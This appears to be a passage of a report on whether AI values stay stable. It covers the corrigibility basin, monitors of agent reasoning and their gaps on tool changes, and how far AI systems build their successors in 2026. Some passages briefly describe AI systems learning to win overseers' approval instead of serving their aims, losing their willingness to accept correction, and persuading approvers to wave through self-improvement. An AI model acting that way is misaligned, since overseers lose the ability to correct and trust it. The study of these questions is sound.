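Good values may also be stable, and the basin around good behaviour might be large. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for a large basin, which *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes and discusses. His argument concerns *corrigible* systems, which help the people in charge of them notice and correct mistakes.

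An agent usually prefers successors that share its own preferences, so a distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet understand them perfectly. It can know that the overseer would want it to understand them better, even before it knows what it will learn. Many imperfect starting points would then lead to the same good outcome.

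Suppose the hospital program's goal is to do what the hospital's managers want, and its current estimate is that they want free beds. If the managers complain about early discharges, their complaints are evidence about its goal. Observation can then correct the mistaken value, because it has become a mistaken belief about what the managers want.

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let e be the error in a system's understanding of what its overseers want, c the fraction of that error that each round of feedback removes, and d the new error that each update adds. Then

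e_new = (1 − c) · e + d.

Suppose each round of updating removes a fraction c of the error in a system's values and then adds a new error d. If c is 0.5 and d is 0.02, an initial error of 0.30 falls to 0.17 after one round and eventually settles at 0.04. If c is zero and d is unchanged, the error grows to 0.50 after ten rounds. Once the error is large enough to stop the system from accepting or understanding corrections, c falls to zero. That threshold is the edge of the basin of attraction, and nobody has measured it for a real system.

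The refund agent shows how c could be negative. Customers rated the agent throughout, but their feedback increased its error because it rewarded the wrong thing. A corrigible system could likewise mistake its overseer's approval for what the overseer wants, and learn to win approval. Its willingness to accept correction might also erode during training, as refusals of harmful requests did in several of these experiments.

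*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that the basin is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find out why it fails and fix it. On this view, corrigibility matters because it keeps the system from interfering with that work. The engineers move the system back towards good behaviour, and they can do so only to the extent that they can find and understand its faults.

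Testers currently have considerable ability to detect mistaken values. Shao and colleagues used an existing safety test to find a drop in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, and a company could run the same test after every update. A mistaken value is also easier to find when its consequences are visible, as when an agent gives away refunds or reveals medical records. When right and wrong values produce the same outputs, a label-free monitor can't tell them apart, so testers have to think of a situation where they would lead to different choices.

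Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can help when the fault appears there. Das and colleagues built a monitor that used labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour from Kimi K2.5 agents. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about 90% of the harmful outputs from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changes to tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning about using it looks harmless.

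### How closed the loops are in 2026

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors, but people still direct it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26% figure, so it is partly a self-assessment.

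OpenAI similarly says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

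These are the companies' own figures, and they measure work on code and experiments, not control over values. A system can write most of the code for its successor while people choose the principles, the training data and the tests. The danger of a self-sustaining value loop grows if AI systems also take over those choices, or if people make them in name only.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, worries that a person might still have to approve each step of an AI's self-improvement but no longer understand it, and let it go ahead because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this with a judge who must decide on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, he argues, people will find it much harder to overrule a system more capable than they are.

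Some researchers hope AI systems will also do the alignment research. Conitzer thinks some help from capable systems is sensible, but that full automation is close to a contradiction, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people do. If people then took no further part, everything would depend on whether that first system was aligned. In this report's terms, its starting state would determine which basin it settled in, and nobody outside the loop would be there to move it to another.

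He would still prefer some automated alignment process to none if companies go ahead anyway. But he notes that new safety failures have appeared in leading models within the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated them. People found these failures because they were still involved, and a fast, fully automated process might leave them no time to find new ones.
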